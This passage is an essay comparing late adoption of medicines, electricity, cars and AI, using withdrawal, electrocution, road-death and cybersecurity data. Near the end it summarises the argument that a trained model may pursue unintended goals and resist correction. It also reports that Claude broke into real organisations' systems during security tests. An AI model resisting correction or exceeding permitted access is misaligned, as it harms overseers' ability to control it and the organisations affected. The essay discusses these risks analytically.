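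The United States approved Dengvaxia in May 2019, only for children who had a laboratory-confirmed earlier infection and lived where dengue was common. American children benefited from what was learned through harm to Filipino children. The early adopter in this case was the poorer country, which helps separate the effect of adopting early from the effect of being poor. Waiting two years would have protected Filipino children who had never had dengue, even though their country would have been just as poor.

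### Do warnings reach every country?

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviewed medicines that at least one country had withdrawn because of side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. Only 43 of the 462 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. The first withdrawal typically came six years after the first report of the side effect, or three years for drugs launched after 1960.

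| Continent | Medicines withdrawn in at least one country | Medicines withdrawn ÷ number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 63 | 1.2 |
| Asia | 150 | 3.3 |
| Australasia and Oceania | 32 | 2.9 |
| Europe | 309 | 6.2 |
| North America | 134 | 5.8 |
| South America | 65 | 5.4 |

Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that harmful drugs are likely to stay on sale longer in Africa. They found that the delay between the first report of harm and the first withdrawal was usually longer in African countries than in Europe or North America. They cite WHO figures showing that only 4% of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring side effects.

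The comparison between continents somewhat exaggerates the problem. Companies launch fewer drugs in Africa, and a country cannot withdraw a drug that was never sold there. Some of Europe's withdrawals may also have been mistakes, since about 71% of all the withdrawals were based on individual case reports.

A later study avoids part of this difficulty by looking at medicines that governments still recommend. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* (Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues, 2019) checked 137 countries' lists of priority medicines. All but one included at least one medicine that another country had withdrawn or refused to approve. Eleven medicines that had been withdrawn worldwide were still on at least one list. Ethiopia's 2014 list included suprofen, a painkiller taken off the world market in 1986 because it damaged kidneys. Thirty-nine lists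 included thioridazine, a psychiatric drug withdrawn in 2005 because it could disturb the heartbeat.

Richer countries had the problem too. Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia each listed one of the 11. Some lists were years out of date, and pharmacies may not have stocked every drug listed. Still, the warnings were public and free, and a ministry only needed someone to check its list against them.

Copying every withdrawal would also be a mistake. RotaShield, an earlier rotavirus vaccine, left the American market in 1999 because it caused a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. Few American children die of rotavirus, so the decision made sense there. In sub-Saharan Africa, rotavirus killed 230,000 children a year, or about 1 for every 130 births. Even a moderately effective vaccine could have saved many more children there than it harmed, but no poorer country went on to use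 RotaShield.

### Bridging studies and borrowed approvals

Repeating every trial in every country would be slow and wasteful. A bridging study is a small local trial that checks whether a medicine tested abroad works and is safe in a new population. Under international guidelines from 1998, regulators should consider differences in people, such as genes and body weight, and in their surroundings, such as diet and medical practice. If neither is likely to matter, a country can accept the foreign evidence. Otherwise it can ask for a study of the difference that might matter.

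Such studies are good at finding differences in dose. The cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, for example, reaches about twice the level in the blood of Asian patients as in white patients, so the American label suggests a lower starting dose for them. Small studies are much worse at finding rare harms. At Taiwan's old rate of 0.23%, the chance that a carbamazepine study would include at least one severe skin reaction depends on its size:

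- With 100 patients: 1 − 0.9977^100 ≈ 21%
- With 1,000 patients: 1 − 0.9977^1,000 ≈ 90%

Countries can also join the original trials. Japan used to expect a separate phase 1 study in Japanese volunteers before Japanese patients took part in a global trial. Since 2023, Japan's regulator has asked for one only when it seems necessary, Hirano and colleagues report. Joining early lets a country find problems before approval and spares its patients a wait. The equivalent for AI would be to persuade developers to test models in Hausa before release.

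Many countries also practise regulatory reliance, in which a regulator gives weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. This lets a country with ten reviewers approve drugs that would take hundreds of people to assess from scratch. WHO runs a related scheme that checks the quality and safety of medicines and vaccines for United Nations agencies and other buyers.

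However, a foreign regulator judges a drug for its own patients and hospitals. Onakpoya and colleagues write that many African authorities are set up to license imports assessed elsewhere, in other populations, and seldom examine the trial data themselves. A Kenyan clinic could not learn from the British approval of chlorproguanil-dapsone how many of its own patients lacked G6PD. The essential medicines lists also suggest that some countries accept foreign approvals but miss later withdrawals. A regulator that relies on a foreign approval should keep following the foreign regulator's warnings and decide whether each one applies at home.

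### How far the comparison with AI holds

Medicines stay the same, so evidence about them accumulates. A carbamazepine tablet contains the same active ingredient in 2026 as in the 1960s. But developers replace AI models often, so a health ministry would need to repeat the AI equivalent of a bridging study for every important update.

A medicine also has a stated dose and purpose. People use the same chatbot to correct their spelling and to ask how much insulin to inject, so a regulator cannot weigh its benefits and harms as a whole. The comparison with medicines works better for AI with a defined purpose, such as screening eyes in Thailand or advising clinicians in Nairobi.

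AI is far easier to test in a new population than a medicine is. The rotavirus trial in Africa took years and involved thousands of infants, while researchers can put 3,000 Hausa questions to a model in a day without endangering a patient. If native speakers find no dangerous answers, the true rate for similar questions is probably below 1 in 1,000. But this kind of test only finds bad answers, and finding out whether patients do better still takes a trial like the one in Nairobi's clinics.

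The causes are also easier to fix with AI. A Hausa speaker's disadvantage need not last as long as a Thai patient's risk from carbamazepine, because developers can retrain a model, while doctors can't change a patient's HLA-B gene and have to prescribe a different drug. Claude Opus 4.8 already failed on harmful requests almost as rarely in six African languages as in English.

Developers can also correct a hosted model in every country at once, but they can't correct copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, just as a drugmaker can't change a drug already in the pharmacy. A faulty update to a hosted model, like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, also reaches every country at once. Medicines usually reach countries one by one, which gives later countries time to learn from earlier ones.

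Medicine has stronger rules than AI. A drug company generally has to prove that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and a doctor who suspects a side effect usually knows what the patient took and where to report it. Most countries don't require the maker of a general chatbot to prove either, and a patient harmed by an app may not know which model it runs on. To make an AI equivalent of the Taiwanese discovery, someone would have to collect such cases and notice what the victims had in common.

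## What happened to safety when electricity reached countries late?

Unlike a medicine, which arrives in a country as a finished product, electricity has to be installed street by street and house by house, and much of its safety depends on the quality of the installation. By the time power lines reached most of India's villages, engineers elsewhere had spent decades learning how to keep electricity from killing people, and India could copy what they had learned. Yet official records suggest that Indians now die from electric shocks at about 20 times the Australian rate.

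### The wires over New York

In the 1880s, companies began lighting American streets with arc lamps, many of which ran on thousands of volts. They hung the wires, often poorly insulated, near telegraph and telephone lines. An arc-light wire that sagged onto a telegraph wire could make it deadly several streets away. During the blizzard of 1888, ice and snow left New York's poles and wires ready to fall at any time, according to Urban Archive's *New Street looking toward Wall Street, Blizzard of 1888*.

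In October 1889, a telegraph lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted on wires above a lunchtime crowd in New York. The mayor ordered the high-voltage arc lights switched off and told the companies to repair or remove their wires. More than a thousand lights went out three days after Feeks died (Jonnes, 2004, *New York City's First Blackout*). A newspaper counted two earlier deaths and 17 injuries in two years, according to h2g2's *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks*. Some New Yorkers became afraid to touch a doorbell or put a key in a lock.

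Some of the warnings came from people with a commercial interest, but the danger was real. American Heritage's *1889 One Hundred Years Ago* quotes Alexander Welsh, an assistant to Thomas Edison, whose company sold a rival system that used lower voltages. Welsh wrote that wherever people saw the big white lights, "death lurks overhead". That November, the Ann Arbor Register's *The Deadly Wires* reported, a horse burned to death after stepping on a fallen telephone wire that had touched a lighting line.

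Britain had accidents too. In 1881 a gardener at Hatfield House, Lord Salisbury's home, died after touching a bare wire that fed the lights. Insurers in both countries also worried about fire, because an overloaded wire could heat up inside a wall.

### How each protection works

Engineers and insurers developed the main protections over about 80 years:

| Protection | Origin | What it prevents | What it misses |
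|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Cotton, wax and rubber at first, plastic later | Contact with live metal | Wires whose covering has cracked, burned or worn away |
| Fuse | Edison patented one in 1880 | Fires from overloaded wires | Most shocks |
| Wiring codes | British engineers' rules of 1882; American national code of 1897 | Dangerous installations | Work that nobody inspects |
| Product testing | American insurers backed a laboratory in 1894 | Badly made appliances and parts | Counterfeits, and good parts installed badly |
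| Earthing | Became standard during the 20th century | Shocks from a metal case that has become live | Direct contact with a live wire |
| Leak detector | 1950s and 1960s | Most shocks in which current escapes to the ground | Shocks to a person who touches both wires of a circuit |

A fuse is a thin piece of metal that melts when too much current flows. It protects the wire better than it protects a person, as a simple calculation shows:

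current = voltage ÷ resistance

Someone with wet hands might have a resistance of about 1,000 ohms. If they touch a 230-volt wire, about 0.23 amps flow through them. A tenth of an amp through the chest can stop the heart, but a household fuse may need 15 amps or more to melt.

Earthing makes fuses more useful. An electrician connects the metal case of a washing machine to the ground through a thick earth wire. If a live wire comes loose inside and touches the case, a very large current flows through the earth wire and blows the fuse, ideally before anyone touches the machine.

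A leak detector compares the current flowing out to an appliance with the current coming back:

leak = current out − current back

A residual-current device compares the current flowing out through a circuit with the current returning. If 5 amps go out and only 4.97 return, 0.03 amps are escaping, perhaps through a child, and the device cuts the power within a fraction of a second. Many countries set the limit at 0.03 amps. Charles Dalziel, an American engineer who studied how shocks affect people, invented a version in 1961 that trips at 0.005 amps.

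Some safety measures had faults that only a later accident exposed. In 1915 two cables shorted out under Broadway, and their non-fireproof insulation filled the New York subway with smoke. One person died and hundreds were hurt, according to The Bowery Boys' *The Horror Underground* (2015).

A country that electrified in the 1990s could require all six protections from the start, which is the latecomer's advantage that Veblen described. A builder in Rajasthan can put a leak detector in a new house for little extra money, while the owner of a 1930s house in Manchester may have to replace old wiring first. But the detector protects the Rajasthan house only if somebody pays for it and installs it correctly.

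### How many people die now

*Accidental Deaths & Suicides in India 2023*, which India's National Crime Records Bureau compiled from police records, reports 13,835 deaths from electrocution, or 9.9 per million people. Another 1,673 people died in fires started by electrical short circuits. *Steady rise in electricity-related fatality rates in India* (Sheth, Gupta and Nhalur, 2025) gives a total of more than 18,000 deaths, but that includes deaths from lightning, which wiring codes can't prevent.

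Estimates put the rate of electrical deaths in Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States at 0.1 to 0.4 per million people a year. Australia's rate may be slightly higher. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Electricity and air pressure* reports 14 deaths in 2023–24, or about 0.5 per million, but in a category that also includes radiation and extreme temperatures.

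Rates of electrical deaths in rich countries have kept falling long after everyone got electricity. Australia and New Zealand had 34 deaths in 2004–05, or 1.39 per million, according to ERAC (2019), the council of the two countries' electrical regulators. ERAC's *Electrical fatality report 2022-23* (2024) describes a decline over 23 years, both for deaths involving customers' equipment and for those involving suppliers' lines.

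Nigeria's electricity regulator counted 109 deaths from electrical incidents in 2025, according to News Times' *Electricity related incidents kill 109 injure 83* (2026). That is about 0.5 deaths per million people, only slightly more than in Australia, but it understates the risk of using electricity in Nigeria because only about 60% of Nigerians have it, and those who do use little.

The following table therefore divides the deaths in three ways. It assumes that nearly all Indians and all Australians have access, and that power stations supply about 1,900 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year in India, 270 in Australia and 38 on Nigeria's grid. These figures are rounded, so small differences in the table mean little.

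| Source of the count | Deaths per million people | Deaths per million people with access | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, police, 2023 | 9.9 | 10 | 7.3 |
| India, electricity authority, 2024–25 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Nigeria, electricity regulator, 2025 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Australia, health agency, 2023–24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Nigeria and Australia have about the same rate per person, but Nigeria's rate per unit of electricity is more than 50 times Australia's. The rate based on India's police figure is about 20 times Nigeria's per person but only two and a half times Nigeria's per unit of electricity.

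Deaths per unit of electricity overstate the danger in poor countries. A family with two bulbs and a fan uses far less power than a family with air conditioning, but faces the same risk from a sagging wire outside. Deaths per person with access seem the fairest of the three measures, although a fallen line can also kill someone who has no electricity at home.

India's trend depends on the denominator too. Between 2013 and 2023, access rose from about 80% of the population to nearly everyone, and electricity generation grew by about two thirds:

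| Deaths from electric shocks in India | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,218 | 13,835 |
| Per million people | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| Per million people with access | about 10 | about 10 |
| Per terawatt-hour | about 9 | about 7 |

The steady rise that Sheth and colleagues describe did occur per head of population, but most of it came from connecting more people to electricity. The risk to each connected person hardly changed, which is still a poor record for a decade in which every known protection was available.

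### Who counts the deaths

The second row of the first table comes from the Central Electricity Authority's *All India Electrical Accidents State Wise Statistics 2024-2025* (2025), which compiles reports from electricity companies and state governments. It lists 6,342 deaths, less than half the police figure for 2023. Bihar, a poor state with more than 120 million people, reported five deaths, which would make it safer than Japan if the count were correct.

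Estimates of electrocution deaths can differ even within one city and one trade. In Delhi police reports from 2016 to 2018, electrocution caused 19% of construction workers' deaths, but an earlier study of autopsies in South Delhi found only 3.45%. *They built this city* considers the higher figure more accurate, partly because electrocution is also a leading cause of death among construction workers in rich countries.

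Nigeria's figures probably miss most deaths. The regulator relies on reports from electricity companies, so someone killed by a faulty kettle or a private generator may never be counted. *Amid Safety Struggles, 451 Nigerians Killed in Electricity-linked Accidents in 48 Months* (Addeh, 2025) gives 115, 109, 115 and 112 deaths for the years 2021 to 2024, and the total for 2025 was 109. These totals are suspiciously stable, because chance alone would typically move a count of that size by about ten from year to year, even if the risk never changed. If connected Nigerians died from electricity as often as connected Indians, Nigeria would have about 1,400 such deaths a year.

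Electrical accidents at home are especially easy to miss, because an electricity company has little reason to record a shock, fatal or not, that didn't involve its own equipment. In a large survey in rural Bangladesh, about 74% of people who had survived an electric shock had received it from a source inside the home, according to *Burden of Lesser-Known Unintentional Non-Fatal Injuries in Rural Bangladesh*. Fatal shocks may happen in different places.

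### Is India safer than early New York was?

The newspaper's count for New York allows only a crude comparison of early and late adopters at the same stage of electrification. Two deaths in two years, in a city of about 1.5 million people, is about 0.7 deaths per million residents a year. That is far below India's rate today, but most New Yorkers had no electricity.

If about 100,000 New Yorkers had been using electricity, one death a year would match India's current rate. Fewer people probably had electric light at home, so early New York was probably more dangerous per user. I would not put much weight on this result, because many others used electric light at work or walked under the wires every night, and a single newspaper may have missed some deaths. A better comparison would need death records and customer numbers from several cities over many years.

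### Late electricity in a rich country

American farms offer a way to separate the effects of getting electricity late from the effects of being poor. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Private companies saw little profit in running miles of wire to a few customers. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had power.

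American farm families who got electricity in 1940 were half a century behind New York, and many were poor by national standards. But they avoided the bare wires and homemade fittings of the 1880s. Electricians typically gave each house a fuse panel and separate circuits for the kitchen and the lights, following a national code that was more than 40 years old. The cooperatives could also hire trained engineers and buy tested parts. Getting electricity late helped these families because the federal government and the country's industry could supply what they lacked.

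It is harder to say whether farmers also died less often than early city users, because they worked outdoors with metal pipes and tall machinery near overhead lines and lived far from a hospital. A fair test would compare deaths per connected household.

India has a similar divide between cities and villages, though without the wealth. Sheth and colleagues report that in 2013 shocks killed 6.7 people per million in cities of more than a million people and 8.6 per million elsewhere. With electrical fires included, the rates were 9.3 and 9.8. The gap per connected person was wider, because many villagers still had no electricity. Most of the big cities had electricity long before the villages did, and their incomes were higher, but their death rates were still many times Australia's.

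Bulgaria also suggests that lateness is not the main problem. *Characteristics of Lethal Electrical Injuries in Central and Northeastern Bulgaria* examined 485 deaths in six districts between 1980 and 2006, about 12 per million people a year. Even without the 35 suicides among them, the rate would be above India's. Nearly every Bulgarian home had been connected for years by then, so a middle-income country can have a death rate like India's long after it finishes electrifying.

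### What kills people where electricity came late

In November 2026 an 11-year-old boy died at an electrical panel in west Delhi. Residents alleged that someone had stolen the panel's cover nearly a month earlier and that the wires had been exposed since (Hindustan Times, *Vikaspuri electrocution death*, 2026). Engineers learned long ago how to protect people from exposed wires, but that protection still depends on someone replacing missing covers.

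More than 90% of the victims in figures from seven Indian states were customers or other members of the public, Sheth and colleagues found. About 61% of the deaths in the Central Electricity Authority's count happened on the networks that carry power to neighbourhoods. Accidental contact with live equipment was the largest recorded cause:

| Recorded cause | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Accidental contact with live equipment | 35% |
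| Neglect of safety measures or lack of supervision | 15% |
| Defective appliances or tools | 11% |
| Unauthorised work | 11% |
| Lack of maintenance | 9% |
| Snapped wires | 9% |
| Other | 10% |

These labels probably understate the role of poor maintenance. "Accidental contact" describes how someone died but not why they could reach the wire. If an official filed the boy's death under that heading, the statistics would not include the missing cover. Companies that fill in the forms also have a reason to prefer a cause that sounds like the victim's fault.

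Informal connections are another danger. People who can't get or afford a legal supply may hook a bare wire over the line outside. The wire bypasses the meter and usually the fuse and leak detector too, and it can fall on a neighbour. Delhi's electricity companies named illegal hooking as a major hazard after 24 electrocution deaths in one monsoon season, according to The Patriot's *Capital records 24 electrocution deaths during monsoon, over 50% from outer Delhi*. In Nigeria, illegal or unauthorised access was the leading cause of electrical deaths in the second quarter of 2024, with 11 deaths, Hallmark News reported.

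Other main causes in Nigeria include snapped wires and vandalism. The Frontier also lists substandard materials and buildings under power lines as causes. A counterfeit circuit breaker can look exactly like a real one but fail to cut the current, so a product-testing rule does little good if nobody checks what shops sell.

In March 2026 a high-voltage cable in Nigeria's Kaduna State fell onto the lower-voltage lines that supplied homes. Three people died, including a toddler and a 10-year-old, according to Chambers' *Health and Safety in the Nigerian Electricity Industry*. Crossed wires had also caused the 1889 panic in New York.

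Upkeep takes a lot of work even when people know what to do. Bhopal, a city in central India, has between 100,000 and 150,000 power and street-light poles, and about 60% of them are thought to have maintenance problems, according to The Hitavada's *60% poles face maintenance concerns, 3 deaths in 45 days* (2026). Workers would have to visit roughly 60,000 to 90,000 poles to fix them. After a man died from touching a live pole outside a shopping mall, someone tied a red cloth around it as a warning.

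Courts can make neglect more costly. In August 2026 India's Supreme Court ruled that electricity authorities can be strictly liable for electrocutions (Mittal, 2026, *Electrocution Deaths Attract Strict Liability On Electricity Boards, Not Absolute Liability*). Under strict liability, a victim's family doesn't have to prove that the authority was careless, but the authority can still raise some defences, which absolute liability would remove.

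Overhead lines remain a problem in rich countries too. Utility equipment was involved in 48% of Ontario's 143 electrical deaths from 2015 to 2024, according to Canadian Electrical Wholesaler's *Electrical Safety Authority Releases 2024 Ontario Electrical Safety Report*. But those 143 deaths amount to only about one per million people a year.

### Cars as a second test

Countries that took up cars late could also copy many safety measures, including seat belts, airbags and drink-driving laws. Yet low- and middle-income countries have about 92% of the world's road deaths and only about 60% of its vehicles. Deaths per person have tended to rise as a poor country buys more vehicles, then fall once it becomes rich enough to build safer roads and enforce its traffic laws.

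India had 183,382 road deaths in 2025 (Hindustan Times, *Road crash deaths rose by 3.5% to 183,382 in 2025*, 2026). With at least 350 million registered vehicles, that is about 5 deaths per 10,000 vehicles. The United States had about 13 deaths per 10,000 vehicles in 1937, when it had a similar number of vehicles per person, and has between one and two today.

India, the late adopter, therefore has a lower death rate than the United States had at the same stage of adoption, but a higher rate than the United States at the same date. Many of India's registered vehicles are no longer on the road, but even if half had been scrapped, the rate would be about 10, still below the American rate in 1937. Motorcycles make up most of India's vehicles, which complicates the comparison, and official figures probably miss some deaths.

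Manufacturers can also sell less safe products in poorer markets. In 2020 Global NCAP, a charity that crash-tests cars, crashed a new Nissan pickup built for Africa into a used one from Europe. It concluded that the driver of the new pickup would probably have died, while the driver of the used one would probably have walked away.

### What carries over to AI

Protections built into a product at the factory reach new countries more easily than those that someone has to install there. A model's safety training comes with the model, as insulation comes with a cable. The limits on what an agent can do inside a ministry's payment system are more like the wiring of a house, because someone local has to set them up and keep checking them as the system changes. A company that strips the filters from an open-weight model to save money takes a risk much like that of a household that hooks a wire over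 a power line.

AI incident counts will warrant the same suspicion as Bihar's figure of five deaths. A country with few reported failures may have safe systems, few users or nobody collecting reports. Its failure rate may also look very different depending on whether it is calculated per resident, per user or per task. Harm from AI can also be harder to trace than an electrocution, which leaves a body and often a burn. A patient who gets worse after bad advice from a chatbot may never suspect the chatbot.

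Electricity, like a medicine, doesn't change, so a good wiring rule can last for decades. A detector can also measure leaking current directly and cut the power when it reaches a fixed limit. AI developers have no equivalent way to measure whether an answer in Hausa is misleading.

Hosted AI models are easier to maintain than power lines because the developer can update a model without visiting each user, while workers in Bhopal have to visit each pole. A poor country's chatbots could therefore be better maintained than its power lines have ever been, provided that someone reports problems to the developer.

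## Does late adoption protect a country from dangers that cross borders?

Many harms from AI occur only where the systems are used. A chatbot can give a Nigerian farmer the wrong pesticide dose only if the farmer asks it, and a faulty welfare system can cut off a family's food only if their government uses it. A country without these systems avoids such harms but also misses any benefits.

Other harms can reach a country where nobody uses AI. A hacker abroad can use AI to break into a Namibian hospital that has never bought any. Airline passengers would carry in a pathogen that someone had engineered with AI's help. If a powerful system acted on its own and nobody, including its developer, could stop it, the damage might reach every country with an internet connection, and perhaps countries without one.

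### Why the adoption date matters little

Suppose that Namibia accounts for 0.02% of the world's AI use, that every use adds equally to the chance of an engineered pandemic, and that this chance is 1% over some period. If Namibia gave up AI, the chance would fall to 0.9998%. Even this small drop overstates Namibia's influence, because the danger comes mainly from the strongest models, which American and Chinese companies will develop whether or not Namibians use AI.

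Late adopters do better on everyday harms when countries are compared at the same stage of adoption, but this comparison doesn't show whether they are safer from dangers that cross borders. A ministry that waits until 2028 to adopt AI is already exposed to the hackers of 2026, and when it adopts AI it will face those of 2028. Waiting can even increase the risk if attackers have AI and the ministry's security staff don't.

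Once such a danger arrives, a country's poverty matters more than when it adopted AI. Covid-19 reached nearly every country within months, but at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of vaccine.

### Failures that leave no lesson

Later users of ChatGPT benefited from OpenAI's mistake with the flattering GPT-4o update because the update did limited damage and OpenAI could withdraw it. If the first serious failure is irreversible, as a pandemic would be, countries that waited may have no corrected version to adopt.

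Suppose that each of ten model generations carries a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

A country that first adopts AI at the tenth generation has already been exposed to about nine tenths of the cross-border risk, even though it used none of the first nine generations.

Some harms are harder to reverse than others. Most organisations recover from a cyberattack, and others can learn from it. A pandemic ends, but its deaths are permanent. Losing control of a powerful system could be permanent too. People can still learn from tests and near misses before the worst happens, as when Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. But everyone benefits from these lessons at the same time, whether or not they use the system involved.

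The evidence is stronger for some of these dangers than for others. More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed it in the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. Criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI. Several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The experts judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of human control, but they disagreed widely about how likely that was in future.

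Newer models don't steadily reduce the biological risk. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons safely 73% of the time in tests simulating software companies' access, down from 94% for Fable 5. On claude.ai, the rate fell only from 92% to 89%.

### Should poorer countries spend time on catastrophic risks?

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that they should. By highly capable AI they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six risks:

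- Companies in rich countries automate work that they used to send abroad.
- Armies and militias get more autonomous weapons from foreign backers, smugglers or adapted commercial products.
- Repressive governments watch and censor people more cheaply, and become harder to remove.
- Persuasive systems manipulate people, especially where trust in technology is high and schooling is limited.
- Systems that developers train on mostly Western text, and correct with mostly Western judgements, push local cultures aside.
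- A system with goals its makers did not intend causes mass death, or even human extinction.

Adopting AI late would delay some dangers, such as a government using it to watch its citizens. But a call-centre worker in Manila can still lose her job because a company in Ohio adopted AI, even if the Philippines uses little AI itself.

The argument about mass death starts with how developers train models. They reward the behaviour they want, but that behaviour is hard to specify exactly, and human graders sometimes approve bad answers. A model can therefore learn a goal its developers didn't intend. Whatever the goal, a capable system is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on and gains resources, so it might resist people who try to correct it. Abungu and colleagues point to small versions of the problem, such as a program that won a game by exploiting glitches. The most disputed step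 is whether such problems would grow into a catastrophe.

Some argue that national laws offer little protection because people can get around a block on a foreign model with a virtual private network, and the computers that run it may be in another country. They want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments while the technology is still under development.

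The obvious reply is that these governments have more urgent things to do. Abungu and colleagues concede that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up much of the governments' attention and money. Liz Orembo's criticism that safety institutes neglect deployment risks supports this reply. A UN scientific panel also warned in July 2026 of a nearer problem, that the rapid and uneven spread of AI may worsen inequality between countries, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

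This reply is stronger as a claim about influence than as one about probability. A health ministry can cheaply check a chatbot and refuse to buy it, but it can't make Anthropic delay a model. Abungu and colleagues say little about what a coalition could offer or threaten, but they may be too pessimistic about regulators. They knew of no Global South regulator that had investigated the use of AI, yet five months before their paper came out, Brazil's data protection authority had stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. Brazil's large market gave Meta a reason to negotiate, and a bloc of smaller countries might do the same.

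The two priorities also compete less than they seem to. Sending one official to a joint African group costs a government little, but setting up its own team to study loss of control over AI could take scarce experts away from checking the systems its clinics use. Watching for outbreaks and keeping software up to date are worth doing however likely one thinks extinction is.

### Who got the models that find software flaws

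In early 2026 Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws, a skill that can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to it for defence. Later Mythos models, such as Mythos 5.1, are the same as the public Fable models without some of the filters.

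Access spread outwards from the United States:

- In April, about 50 partners started work. The nine that Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) names, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, are all American. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software. It planned to add British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).
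- In May, the company was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries and central banks, at the request of Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey. South Africa is a member, as TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) notes.
- On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. BT became the first British company to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*).
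- The US export order of June 12 did not cut off everyone. The American companies Cisco and Dragos kept the preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.
- By June 27, Washington had let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms again, the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported.

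Demand exceeded supply even in the United States. GARP, an association of risk managers, quotes the Federal Reserve's vice chair as saying that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access.

Anthropic's announcement does not name the 15 countries, so it is unclear how many are late adopters. Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is not a formal entry requirement, but only about 16 countries have that many people. A company that ran every hospital computer in Namibia would seem unimportant by this measure, even though it might be very important to Namibians.

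Countries outside the programme still benefit when its members repair shared software. If Amazon fixes its cloud service, an African bank that uses it gets the fix. In *One company's conscience is not a governance framework*, the commentator enamara responds to this argument that "inherited security is inherited fragility". The bank depends on decisions that it can't influence. The bank also has its own software, which Amazon won't check. It could check that code with a weaker public model, since Anthropic sells a scanning product based on Claude Opus 4.8, but it would need staff to act on the results.

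Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sees a precedent in the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. American companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad or left foreign markets. The EU negotiated relief for its members, and African countries benefited only later. Abdillahi wants African governments to negotiate access to AI as a bloc, because building their own systems could take five to ten years.

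The weak encryption eventually put Americans at risk too. In 2015 researchers found that many websites, including some belonging to the US government, still accepted the old export version. Attackers could trick modern browsers into using it and then read the traffic.

### Why a repair can endanger those who don't install it

By June 2026, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Checking, reporting and repairing them now took longer than finding them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models between December 2026 and June 2027, perhaps without safeguards against misuse.

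Repairs help only those who install them, and they can put others in more danger. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and so work out where the flaw was:

days exposed = days taken to install the repair − days attackers need to devise an attack

Suppose a ministry takes 12 days to install a software repair and attackers take 10 days to exploit the flaw. The ministry is exposed for two days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the ministry is exposed for 11 days, even though it installs repairs as quickly as before.

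In October 2026, defenders had even less time to respond to two flaws in the programming language PHP. About three quarters of websites use PHP, and the flaws could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. Researchers had suspected a weakness in 2024 but couldn't find a way to exploit it until they used OpenAI's models (Tredger, 2026, *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*). Word then leaked, and the first attacks came on October 17, four days before the repair was released. Mass activity began shortly after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Even someone who installed the repair within minutes had been exposed for four days.

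Many servers had no official fix to install. Modat, a security company, scanned PHP services the day before the release. Its *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that 79% of those with a readable version number ran a version that PHP's developers no longer support. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* confirms that versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. Some hosting companies write their own fixes for old versions, so not all of these servers were defenceless. TechCentral's *Critical PHP vulnerabilities put a large part of the web at risk* (2026) reported that the EU's emergency response team advised taking any site offline if its owners couldn't fix it.

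Old software is not mainly a problem of poor countries. Modat counted 1.89 million PHP servers, of which 1.41 million ran an unsupported version. The United States, China, Japan, Germany, France and Russia together had about 997,000 servers, which leaves about 890,000 everywhere else. Even if every server elsewhere was out of date, at least 520,000 in those six countries must have been too:

1,410,000 − 890,000 = 520,000

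That is more than half of their servers.

African governments responded at different speeds. Tunisia's cybersecurity agency issued an alert on October 21, the day of the repair (allAfrica, 2026, *Failles PHP2Shell*). A warning from Namibia's communications regulator and incident team was reported two days later (van der Walt, 2026, *Cran warns about PHP vulnerability*). That same day, South Africa's Presidency announced that its website was temporarily unavailable (Dolley, 2026, *SA's Presidency website taken down as cybersecurity flaw sparks warnings*). South Africa had some warning that its sites were weak, because in June the news agency GroundUp had found more than 4,400 security flaws in government websites outside the state's main IT network, with one server in five vulnerable (allAfrica, 2026, *Wild Goats and Open Gates*).

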